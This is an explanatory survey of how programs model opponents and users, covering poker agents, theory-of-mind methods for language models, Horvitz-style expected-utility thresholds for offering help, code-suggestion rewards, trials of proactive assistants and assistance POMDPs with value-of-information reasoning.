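Søndberg-Jeppesen and colleagues tested the idea in a game where two players blow a ball around a small table, each trying to move it to squares that are secretly valuable to them. The level-1 type plays as if its opponent moves at random, and the level-2 type plays as if its opponent is level 1. One program included levels 1 and 2 and the random type from the start. Another started with only levels 1 and 2 and switched to the random type if both became impossible. The table shows average scores over 100 games.

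| Actual opponent | Random type from the start | Random type only as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.5 | 11.2 |
| Level 1 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| Level 2 | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Level 3, on neither list | 2.9 | −1.7 |

Including the random type from the start helped against a random opponent but hurt when one of the other types was correct. After ten moves against a level-1 opponent, the program gave the random type a probability of 0.85. Søndberg-Jeppesen and colleagues do not explain why. Individual scores varied so much that the advantage against level 3 could be due to chance.

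Programs also lost points when they overestimated an opponent's sophistication. A program designed to beat level 3 won by 35.8 points on average against a level-3 opponent but lost by 16.5 to a level-1 opponent.

A random type can also help show that none of the other types fits. Suppose there are only two types, equally likely at first, and the user does something to which one gave a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.01. The first type ends up with a probability of 0.67, although it predicted the action very badly. If we add a random type with a prior of 0.1 that gives the action a probability of 0.125, the random type ends up with 0.48. Albrecht and Stone point out that a posterior compares models only with each other, so all the probability can go to a model that is badly wrong. They suggest also testing whether the most probable model's predictions match what the other agent does.

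### Programs that learn to read an opponent

Many strong poker programs don't use earlier hands. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) adds a neural network that summarises each past hand and then combines the summaries. The program learns which patterns matter by training against weak players, strong players and older copies of itself, without an explicit prior or list of opponent types.

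In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won 1.10 big blinds (the game's standard betting unit) per hand against the kinds of weak player it had trained with, and 1.16 against unfamiliar ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. A similar program that never had access to past hands also won only about 0.5, which suggests that the drop did not happen just because the network had always trained with that history. Nearly all the test opponents played fixed strategies, so the results are weak evidence of how the program would perform against opponents who change theirs.

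Language models can read a written history without special training. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten of them play 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. The models played in blocks of 100 hands. They had the full record of the block and saw both players' cards after every hand, even if someone had folded. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. The study didn't test the models without the history, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the winners' advantage came from modelling their opponents.

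*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates inferring an opponent's expectations from using them, by testing models against programmed opponents whose expectations the researchers can look up. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. GPT-5.4 picked the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected it to do, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the correct figure. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%. The first comparison covered only 54 decisions, and newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that the model found it easier to use information about an opponent than to infer it.

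A game-playing program can win even when its forecasts are overconfident. If the opponent will choose the first option with probability 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 leads to the same move as a forecast of 0.55. But an assistant that weighs the benefit of helping against the harm of interrupting needs the actual probability.

Evidence is mixed on how well programs handle an opponent who changes strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models playing repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate, detected a change of strategy within a few rounds but adapted less well than people.

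### Particle filters written in sentences

Language models can also supply what a game designer would otherwise specify. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model writes the hypotheses about a person and supplies the likelihoods for Bayes' rule.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to mental states that change. Its method, thought-tracing, keeps four written guesses about what a person thinks. After each event, the language model revises the guesses and rates how likely each one makes the person's action, on a six-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". If a few guesses have most of the weight, the method resamples them, and if they become too similar, it has the model paraphrase them.

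Unlike a true particle filter, this method counts the person's latest action twice. The language model sees the action when it revises the guesses, then scores them by how well they explain it. A full calculation would correct for this, but Kim and colleagues leave the correction out because most commercial models do not provide the probabilities it requires. Paraphrasing also adds new wording without necessarily adding a new explanation.

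In tests about a person searching a house, thought-tracing made all four models better at identifying what the person believed. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 74.5% to 78.4%. But all four became worse at identifying what the person wanted, and Llama 3.3's score fell from 42.9% to 27.6%. When the models also reasoned step by step before answering, thought-tracing had mixed effects on their answers about goals. An assistant needs to know the user's goal, so better tracking of beliefs may not be enough.

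### How a user differs from an opponent

| | Poker opponent | User of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the program knows in advance | The aim of the game, the legal moves and the odds of each deal | Often only which actions the software can record |
| What it has to infer | How the opponent plays | Goals, needs, beliefs and preferences |
| Missing evidence | The cards in folded hands | Why the user paused or closed a window |
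| Typical changes | Deliberate changes of style, and learning | New tasks, growing skill and reactions to the assistant |
| Length of the record | Perhaps 200 hands | Sometimes a few actions before help stops being useful |
| Effect of being understood | The opponent loses money | The user usually benefits |

The treatment of folded hands also works well for assistants. When a user closes a help window, an assistant can average over the possible reasons, such as bad timing, bad advice or a dislike of help, instead of choosing one. It can also get stuck, as Vexbot can, if it concludes too early that someone never wants help, because it will then stop making offers and won't see the evidence that it was wrong.

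Motion models also carry over to users, and Bard and Bowling mention customers whose tastes drift and website visitors whose goals change. Users may be easier to follow than poker players, because they often change goals at recognisable moments, such as after saving a file. A designer could have the model assign a higher probability to a switch at those points. The prior matters more when records are short, but user modelling has no equivalent of a fair deck from which to calculate it.

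The largest difference between a poker program and an assistant is what each needs to know. A poker program that predicted its opponent perfectly could exploit them without knowing the reasons for their play. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an assistant with equally perfect predictions about a user could not work out from them which choices were mistakes. When its model is wrong, a poker program loses its own money, sometimes a lot if it plays the best response to that model, while an assistant wastes the user's time.

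Users can make up for some of this by explaining themselves. Someone working on a spreadsheet can say that they want a chart, whereas a poker player has no reason to answer honestly about a bluff, so the program has to pay for a call to see the cards. But some users also have a reason to mislead the system. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT might imitate an adult's habits, which makes the problem for OpenAI's age classifier much closer to poker.

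## How sure a system must be before it acts

An assistant that estimates a 62% chance that a user wants help must still decide whether that is high enough to act. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Horvitz considers four outcomes, since the user either has the suspected goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. He assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The table gives invented values for the spreadsheet example, where acting means opening a help window.

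| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Open the help window | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Missed help is worth 0.4 because the user may still find the command on their own. Correct silence is worth 0.8 because the user can keep working but gains nothing.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal *G*, and let *A* stand for acting. The expected utilities are

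$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Horvitz draws these as two straight lines that cross where acting and not acting are equally good. Setting them equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold probability:

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+B}, \qquad L = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G), \qquad B = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)$$

*L* is the loss from a needless action and *B* is the gain from a wanted one. In the example, *L* is 0.8 and *B* is 0.6, so the threshold *p*\* is 0.57. The program should open the window at 0.625 and do nothing at 0.40. Both figures came from the same menu search and pause. They differ only in whether the program treated these clues as independent, so whether the window opens depends on an assumption the user never sees.

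Only the ratio of *L* to *B* affects the threshold, so a designer can set it without measuring *L* or *B* on an absolute scale. The threshold also depends on the situation. If the user is in a hurry and missed help is worth only 0.1, *p*\* falls to 0.47. If the screen is large enough that the window covers nothing important, a needless window might be worth 0.3 instead of 0, and *p*\* falls to 0.45.

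### Asking first

The program could also ask whether the user wants help. A question does less harm than an unwanted window, but it is worth less than immediate help to someone who wants it. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 if the user wants help and 0.55 if not. Compared with silence, asking loses 0.25 if the user doesn't want help and gains 0.45 if they do, so by the formula, asking is better when the probability that the user wants help is above 0.36. Compared with asking, acting loses 0.55 if the user doesn't want help and gains 0.15 if they do, so acting is better above 0.79. The program should therefore ask when the probability is between 0.36 and 0.79.

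If the user is concentrating, a needless question might have a utility of only 0.30, which shrinks the range for asking to between 0.53 and 0.67. If that utility were below 0.20, asking would never be the best choice. The table applies these utilities to the two estimates.

| Probability of need | Is the user concentrating? | Open the window | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
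| 0.625 | No | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.55 | Ask |
| 0.625 | Yes | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Ask |
| 0.40 | No | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.64 | Ask |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | Do nothing |

If the user isn't concentrating, the program should ask under either estimate, so the disagreement about the pause doesn't affect the decision. Some of the margins between options are also very small. Near a threshold, choosing the second-best option loses little if the probability is about right.

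### LookOut

Horvitz applied this scheme in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for answers such as "yeah" or "go away". How long it waited depended on the probability that the user wanted the service. If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

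LookOut could also do less when it had less information. If it couldn't find a specific time in the message, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Even a wrong guess usually put the user near the right part of the calendar.

The program also had a model of when to offer help. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, but the delay levelled off for very long ones. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help, and it could adjust the wait for each user by observing how they handled email. Horvitz does not report how often users wanted its offers.

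### Where the utilities come from

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change. They could also directly set the thresholds for asking and acting, but any threshold implies a judgement about utilities. Someone who sets the threshold between acting and doing nothing at 0.75 is treating a needless action as three times as bad as a missed one.

The Lumière prototype had a simpler control, which Horvitz describes as a slider on the help window that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more" and moved the threshold. Most people can tell when a program interrupts too often, even though few could say whether missed help is worth 0.4. But a slider relies on people using it, and the users of Lilsys almost never touched its timer switch. The slider also sets one threshold for every situation, whether or not the user is concentrating.

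In *Who's Asking For Help?*, Hui and Boutilier (2006) tried to infer the utilities from the user's behaviour. Their program suggested word completions in a text editor. It estimated how frustrated and needy the user was at the moment, and how easily distracted and independent they were in general. Jamming the keys or clicking rapidly suggested frustration, while deleting many characters suggested need. The benefit of an accepted suggestion and the harm of a rejected one both depended on these estimates.

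In simulations, the program identified all 36 types of user, usually within 20 to 150 words. For one needy and dependent type, it scored an average of 0.93 per step, compared with 1.64 for a second program that always made suggestions. For a highly independent type, the first program scored −2.15 and the second scored −10.29. A program that never made suggestions would have scored 0, so the first program still bothered independent users more than it helped them.

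Hui and Boutilier then tested the program with four people typing on an unfamiliar Dvorak keyboard. Three preferred constant suggestions, although typing was fastest with none. The program had inferred that all four were needy and dependent, but its preset rewards and penalties kept it from offering suggestions constantly. Hui and Boutilier concluded that the program should learn each person's utilities as well as their type. That would also require deciding whether a user's utility means what they prefer or how fast they type, since the setting most people preferred was not the fastest.

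A new assistant has no history with its user. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give it a starting point by having language models play 1,000 people for a simulated week each. The simulated people reacted to offers of help and explained their preferences about timing, priorities, autonomy, style and setting. A small model learned from about 100,000 of these reactions, then adapted to each real user through feedback on their own device. In a study with 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted.

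Human raters judged 67% of a sample of the simulated people's preferences usable, 25% borderline and 8% unusable. Work made up 24% of the simulated activities, compared with 6.5% in a time-use survey of similar people. An assistant trained on these simulations may therefore start out better at predicting how people want help at work than at home.

### When the probability is wrong

A correct threshold can still produce bad decisions if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, and refining the utilities would not fix this. Suppose the spreadsheet program estimates a 0.7 probability that the user wants help, at moments when users want it only half the time. Since 0.7 is above the 0.57 threshold, the program opens the window, for an average utility of 0.5. Doing nothing would have been worth 0.6.

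Such an error can arise from LookOut's training. Its classifier learned from about 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 that were not. If only one in 20 messages in a real inbox is relevant, a message that gets a probability of 0.8 based on that even split should get only about 0.17. Horvitz does not describe a correction for this. LookOut could keep learning from the user's email, which might reduce the error if the program kept the true proportion of relevant messages.

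Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use two probabilities, one that the user needs help and one that they would accept an offer. If *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the harm from a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the harm from missing a need, the system makes an offer when

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}$$

If the need is certain, this is Horvitz's threshold, which is 0.57 with the spreadsheet utilities. If the probability of need is 0.625, the required chance of acceptance rises to 0.68.

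In one test, Fu and colleagues compared three thresholds without the rest of their system. They used a benchmark of recorded and simulated activity in coding, writing and daily life.

| Threshold | Wanted moments caught | Offers that were wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92% | 28% | 81% |
| Based on the two kinds of harm | 39% | 40% | 47% |
| Based on both harms and the estimated need | 72% | 32% | 70% |

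The simplest threshold did best. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated estimates of need, but that may not be the whole problem. A stricter threshold normally misses more of the moments when the user wants help, but a smaller share of its offers are mistaken. The second, stricter threshold missed more of those moments, and a larger share of its offers were mistaken, which suggests that the system's highest scores were not its most reliable. Rescaling the scores could not correct this, because it would leave them in the same order.

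The full system did better after training on examples chosen partly for the accuracy of their probabilities. It caught 99% of the moments when users wanted help, and 23% of its offers were wrong. Without this training, the same model caught 74% of those moments, and 27% of its offers were wrong, so the training mainly helped it detect more needs. The system also reasons for longer when its estimate is close to the threshold. Acting and not acting are then almost equally good on the current estimate, so the extra reasoning is useful only if it can change that estimate substantially.

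In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small network, rather than the language model, decides when to act. It uses the connections between recent events and files, applications and websites to decide, in about 11 milliseconds, whether to call a language model and which of these items to tell it about. Adding the network improved F1 for all 14 language models tested, by an average of 16.7 points. But F1 was only 3.2 points lower when the language model was called at every event with the same information, so most of the improvement came from the information and instructions, and less from the timing. In the training data, moments that called for help outnumbered those that did not, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary work, where help is probably needed much less often.

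Results on this benchmark also depend heavily on the test set-up. When Fu and colleagues tested an untrained model, Qwen3-8B, 27% of its offers were wrong. Liu and colleagues used a different judge and found that 85% of the model's offers were wrong.

### What the probability is based on

Two equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, give the example of a home assistant that might adjust the lights automatically in a situation where it has often seen a person adjust them, but only suggest the change in a situation new to it. They argue that an assistant should estimate how much of its prediction comes from data about this person and how much from data about people in general. It should also distinguish a lack of data from real variation in what the person wants.

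These distinctions matter because the assistant can learn, although they don't affect the expected utility of a single decision, which depends only on the probability. Suppose two spreadsheet users each have a 60% chance of wanting help. The first user's estimate comes from 100 earlier occasions. The second's comes from other users, and the assistant gives it the weight of two observations. If both refuse an offer, the first user's probability falls to 0.59, still above the threshold of 0.57, and the second's falls to 0.40. Asking the second user is more useful because the answer could change what the assistant does next time.

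The source of the uncertainty also affects whether to ask and what to ask. If the assistant knows little about a person, An and colleagues suggest asking about their usual preference, such as whether they like the blinds closed in the afternoon. If it knows the preference but not the situation, it could ask whether the person is using the screen now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, waiting may be better than asking. And if someone's choices still vary after long observation, the assistant should stop asking, because they may have no fixed preference.

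An and colleagues propose this but have not tested it with users. It would also be hard for an assistant to tell whether a person's behaviour really varies or depends on something the assistant cannot observe. For example, someone who seems to open the blinds at random may do so whenever a neighbour goes out.

### The Office Assistant

The Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, usually called Clippy in English, is the best-known attempt at unrequested help, but it did not use the threshold to decide when to offer it. The Assistant used Lumière's Bayesian methods to interpret a question and its context, though according to Horvitz, only when users asked for help. The Office team used a relatively simple set of rules to make the character appear with unrequested tips.

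Horvitz's group worried that this would distract people. They had hoped that a later version would use Lumière's probability and threshold instead. The prototype's help window did not take over the keyboard, and if the user ignored it, it displayed an apology and closed. The prototype therefore estimated how likely an offer was to be needless and also reduced the loss from a needless offer.

Clippy did not base its tips on expected utility, so its poor reputation is weak evidence against that approach. It also doesn't show that the approach would have worked. Horvitz was describing his own group's rejected design, and he reports no trial comparing it with the rules Microsoft shipped.

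### Thresholds for code suggestions

Code editors now make a similar decision every time a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Its simplified training reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *q* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of

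$$0.75q - 0.25(1-q) = q - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length. Jackson and colleagues add that in 2022 GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, filtered out suggestions that scored below 15%, with the score probably based on the chance of acceptance.

Such low thresholds make sense if a programmer can ignore a suggestion by continuing to type. In the spreadsheet example, *p*\* would also be 0.25 if a needless window were worth 0.6 instead of 0. A system can therefore help more often, without predicting any better, if its mistakes are less disruptive.

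After training, Cursor's model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same amount of programming, that works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions. If acceptance is a good measure of usefulness, the training did not reduce the number of useful suggestions.

Acceptance can be a poor measure of whether a suggestion helped. Researchers using records from 535 programmers found that a filter could hide many suggestions that the programmers would have rejected, but that using acceptance as the reward could lower the quality of the suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a similar problem with Copilot, where a heavy focus on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Because a programmer gains little from accepting a suggestion and deleting it a minute later, the company began to count how many accepted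 characters stayed in the code.

### Trials of proactive assistants

Three studies gave programmers an assistant that could start a conversation. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students spent 20 minutes with a proactive assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 people used one version that waited for requests and two that didn't. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professionals through five days of their own work.

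| Study | Benefit | Acceptance | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | 12% to 18% more test cases passed | 80% to 90% preferred the proactive assistant | Only 47% preferred it when suggestions came more often |
| Pu and colleagues | 19 to 20 seconds to interpret a response, against 35 without proactive help | Users engaged with 53% of 398 proactive acts | 12% were disruptive, and users ignored or missed 35% |
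| Kuo and colleagues | 66% said they completed tasks faster | Users engaged with 52% of offers made after they had saved a finished change | Users dismissed 62% of offers made after they had declined an edit |

The frequent version of Chen, Zhu and colleagues' proactive coding assistant waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed five at a time instead of three. It raised test scores about as much as one of the versions that made suggestions less often, but people found it distracting. They opened more suggestions per task and copied fewer. The improvement over an ordinary chatbot may not have come from proactive timing, though, because only the proactive assistants could see the user's code.

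In Pu and colleagues' study, users also felt more efficient with proactive help, but they did not finish tasks significantly faster. They rated disruption at 1.6 out of 7 when the assistant waited for requests, 4.6 when it intervened without any sign of what it was doing, and 3.8 when a visible cursor showed where it was working. The difference between 4.6 and 3.8 could be due to chance.

The trials' results are more consistent on timing. In Pu and colleagues' trial, users engaged with 67% of the interventions that came after they ran a program. They disliked being interrupted during pauses because they were often thinking about a difficult problem. Kuo and colleagues also found that people were most receptive at natural breaks. Kuo and colleagues' assistant treated a declined edit as a sign that the developer still needed help, but users engaged with only 31% of the offers that followed.

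A 31% chance would be too low even for asking a question under the spreadsheet utilities, and a 52% chance would justify asking but not acting. Kuo and colleagues' assistant did ask, by showing a small cue that developers could open, after early users had found automatic opening of the chat intrusive.

Developers in the study responded to suggestions in 45 seconds on average when the assistant had started the chat, and in 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. The difference may overstate the benefit, since people probably start a chat when they have a harder question. Only 27% rated the suggestions reliable. Engagement rates stayed stable over the five days, but the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8, and the people who stopped may have been those who disliked the offers.

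Trials outside programming have mostly measured participants' opinions. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports a week-long trial in which writers felt help was well timed when it suited what they were trying to do at that moment. They also wanted to choose the kinds of support in advance and to be free to ignore suggestions. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested an assistant in augmented-reality glasses that guides people through tasks step by step. Most of the 20 participants did not find it intrusive, but two who already knew the task wanted shorter messages.

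In *ProAgent* (2025), 85% of 20 participants viewed a wearable personal assistant positively. They valued direct information and found other systems less useful when those systems only asked whether they needed help. This is evidence against assuming that asking is a safe middle course. If asking were worth only 0.60 to a spreadsheet user who wants help, instead of 0.85, the range in which asking is best would shrink from 0.36–0.79 to 0.56–0.58. A question that includes something useful, such as the name of the menu, might keep more of its value.

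None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether people would keep such an assistant switched on for months. Tang and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore or disable the help. When that happens, a needless offer also makes later, better offers less valuable. If this effect added 0.3 to the loss from a needless help window, the threshold would rise from 0.57 to 0.65.

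## Helping over many steps while the goal is still uncertain

The threshold in the previous section is based on comparing one action with doing nothing, without considering what happens afterward. But an assistant usually gets many chances to act during a task, and what the user does between them reveals more about the goal.

### The assistance POMDP

In an assistance POMDP, the user's goal is the hidden part of the state. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies the model to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks to pick up one of several objects. The table lists the parts of the model for the robot arm and, for comparison, the spreadsheet.

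| Part of the model | Robot arm | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state | Position of the arm | The sheet and any open menus |
| Hidden state | The object the person wants | The task the user is working on |
| Actions | Movements of the arm | Preparing a chart, asking, doing nothing |
| Observations | Joystick inputs | Clicks, pauses and typing |
| Objective | Reach the object at the lowest total cost, with a penalty for departing from the person's commands | Finish the task with the least time and interruption |

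The helper keeps a belief *b*, the probability of each goal, and updates it with Bayes' rule. Javdani and colleagues assume that the probability of a series of inputs falls exponentially as its cost for a given goal rises, much as for a Boltzmann-rational user. They count only the person's inputs as evidence. If the program also counted the arm's own movements, each movement towards an object it already rated as likely would raise that object's probability further, much as happened with Lumière's hidden experts.

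The lowest expected cost from a visible state *x* and a belief *b* is

$$V(x,b) = \min_a \Big[ \sum_g b(g)\,C(x,g,a) + \sum_u P(u \mid x',b)\,V(x',b_u) \Big]$$

The first sum is the expected immediate cost of action *a*. The second covers all later costs, and so accounts for any benefit from a better-informed belief. Here *x*′ is the new visible state, *u* is the user's next input, and *b*<sub>*u*</sub> is the belief after that input.

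Exact solutions are hard to compute because a plan needs an action for every series of inputs that might occur. With three actions and two possible inputs, a four-step plan contains 15 decisions, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, plans. For five steps there are about 600 trillion. Algorithms can skip most of these, but Fern and Tadepalli proved, in a result cited by Javdani and colleagues, that choosing the best suggestion is PSPACE-complete even if the assistant only suggests actions that the user accepts or rejects. This almost certainly rules out a fast exact method for large problems. Fern and Tadepalli also showed that a simple greedy policy loses only a limited amount compared with the best one. Gori and colleagues note that practical methods restrict the problem, for instance by assuming that the system already knows how a person with each goal behaves.

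### When waiting beats acting

Suppose the spreadsheet user has one of two goals, and *p* is the probability of the likelier one. Helping with the right goal now saves the user four steps, and helping with the wrong one costs them three. If the program waits one step, the user's next move reveals the goal, but help then saves only three steps. The expected saving from acting now is

$$4p - 3(1-p) = 7p - 3$$

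Acting now saves more than three steps on average only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 0.86. If the system compared acting now with never acting, the threshold would be 3/7, or about 0.43. With two goals, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system would never wait. At *p* = 0.6, it would save 1.2 steps on average, instead of the three it would save by waiting.

Now suppose the next move reveals the goal only half the time. Otherwise the program must act on the old probability, when the right help saves three steps and the wrong help still costs three. Waiting is then worth

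$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5\,(6p - 3) = 3p$$

The threshold for acting at once falls to 0.75, because waiting is less likely to settle the question.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better the helper can expect to do by choosing its action after an observation *o* instead of before it:

$$VoI = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a EU(a \mid o) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

The value of information cannot be negative if the same actions remain available, because the helper can always ignore what it has learned. It is zero if the same action would be best whatever the observation. In the example with *p* = 0.6, knowing the goal one step from now raises the expected saving from 0.6 to 3 steps, so the information is worth 2.4 steps. Acting now would save 1.2 steps, so the delay alone loses 0.6. Waiting is therefore better by 1.8 steps.

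Asking the user is another way to learn the goal. Suppose asking also takes one step and always reveals the goal, but answering is a nuisance equivalent to half a step. The table gives the expected saving for each option at *p* = 0.6, depending on how often the user's next move would reveal the goal anyway.

| Option | Always | Half the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
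| Watch for one step, then act | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then act | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The system does better to watch when the user is about to reveal the goal anyway, and to ask when the user's next actions would look much the same whatever they wanted.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to language models. In its method, REVOIR, a model writes several guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each candidate question, the model simulates the user's answer, updates the guesses and estimates how good the resulting action would be. It asks a question only if this value, minus the user's effort of reading and answering, is higher than the value of acting at once.

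An assistant that is only deciding whether to open the chart dialog doesn't need to know the chart's colour, even though the colour may be very uncertain. Many other methods might ask about it anyway, because they choose questions that reduce uncertainty as much as possible. On a set of ambiguous questions, versions of REVOIR that relied on uncertainty gave answers of similar quality with GPT-5.4-mini, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

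In a second test, a simulated robot cooked for people with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had no information about, compared with about 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. It beat a policy of always asking by about six percentage points, but only when its instructions included examples of other people's preferences. Without those examples, it performed about as well as that policy while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

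REVOIR also accounts for what the assistant can learn by acting and being corrected. If a draft chart is quick to produce and easy to reject, the user's response to it can tell the assistant as much as an answer to a question, and the draft may already be what the user wants. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer total interactions, counting both questions and corrections, while the other methods needed more. The same reasoning would favour asking before an action that is hard to undo.

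REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only when followed by another. Language models simulated all of its users, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer.

Language models do not reliably ask clarifying questions unprompted. In one experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models had to work out which of a person's goals a robot did not know about, and none asked a question without being prompted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that having ordinary reasoning models use more effort generally made them ask less. Training may help. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a method that removes details from a full description of an image and rewards the assistant for recovering them from simulated users, who may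 run out of patience.

### Three ways to act on several possible goals

A helper that has to act before it knows the goal can commit to the most likely goal, pick one at random, weighted by probability, or choose the action with the best expected result across all the goals. Suppose the user wants a chart with probability 0.6 and formatting with probability 0.4, and the helper can't wait. The table shows how many steps each action would save over the rest of the task.

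| Action | If the goal is a chart | If the goal is formatting | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the chart dialog | 4 | −3 | 1.2 |
| Open the formatting dialog | −3 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Select the data | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A helper that commits opens the chart dialog and saves 1.2 steps on average. One that samples opens the chart dialog 60% of the time and the formatting dialog otherwise, saving an average of 0.64 steps. Neither ever selects the data, because that is not the best action for either goal. A helper that averages over both goals prefers to select the data until the probability that the user wants a chart rises above 5/7 (about 0.71).

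Javdani and colleagues use this averaging method under the name hindsight optimization. For each goal, they calculate *Q*<sub>*g*</sub>, the total cost of taking an action now and then acting perfectly for that goal. They then weight these costs by the belief:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a)$$

This is much easier than solving the POMDP, since each *Q*<sub>*g*</sub> is an ordinary planning problem with a known goal. But the formula assumes that the helper will know the goal from the next step onwards, whatever it does now, so it gives the helper no reason to seek information. In the earlier example, the formula would give watching a value of 3 in all three columns of the table, and the helper would never ask. If the user's next move revealed nothing, watching would actually save only 0.6 steps, compared with 2.5 for a question.

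The assumption does less harm with a joystick, because the person provides evidence as they keep steering. Javdani and colleagues also thought people would find repeated questions from a robot arm frustrating.

Ten people with experience in robotics tested the method, each using the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. A comparison method predicted the most likely object and mixed its own movements with the person's, giving more help as the hand came closer. People finished significantly faster and with less joystick input under hindsight optimization. Much of the gain probably came at the start, when moving forward brought the hand closer to all three objects but the comparison method gave little or no help.

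Yet people leaned towards the slower method. On a scale from 1, a strong preference for that method, to 7, a strong preference for hindsight optimization, the average was 2.9, though with ten people this could be chance. They felt less in control when the arm moved by itself. Some let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object, while others often steered against it. The cost function already penalised departures from the person's commands, but perhaps not enough for those who steered against the arm.

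*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similarly cautious household robot. It guesses several possible goals, predicts the steps a person would take towards each, and looks for a step that appears in many of the predictions. The value of a step is roughly the share of predictions that include it, multiplied by the time the robot would save, minus the robot's effort and a penalty for disturbing the home. Suppose someone has picked up two forks, and the robot cannot tell whether they are setting the dining table or the coffee table. They will need plates either way, so the robot hands over the plates and lets the person choose the table. MindZero, the trained model in the section on inferring goals, helped less when it gave only one hypothesis.

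### When averaging over goals fails

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) compare averaging with sampling when a person gives ambiguous instructions. They tested their program, CLIPS, in a puzzle where the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors. Keys open doors of the same colour, and a robot can fetch keys or unlock doors. The person moves for a while and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys.

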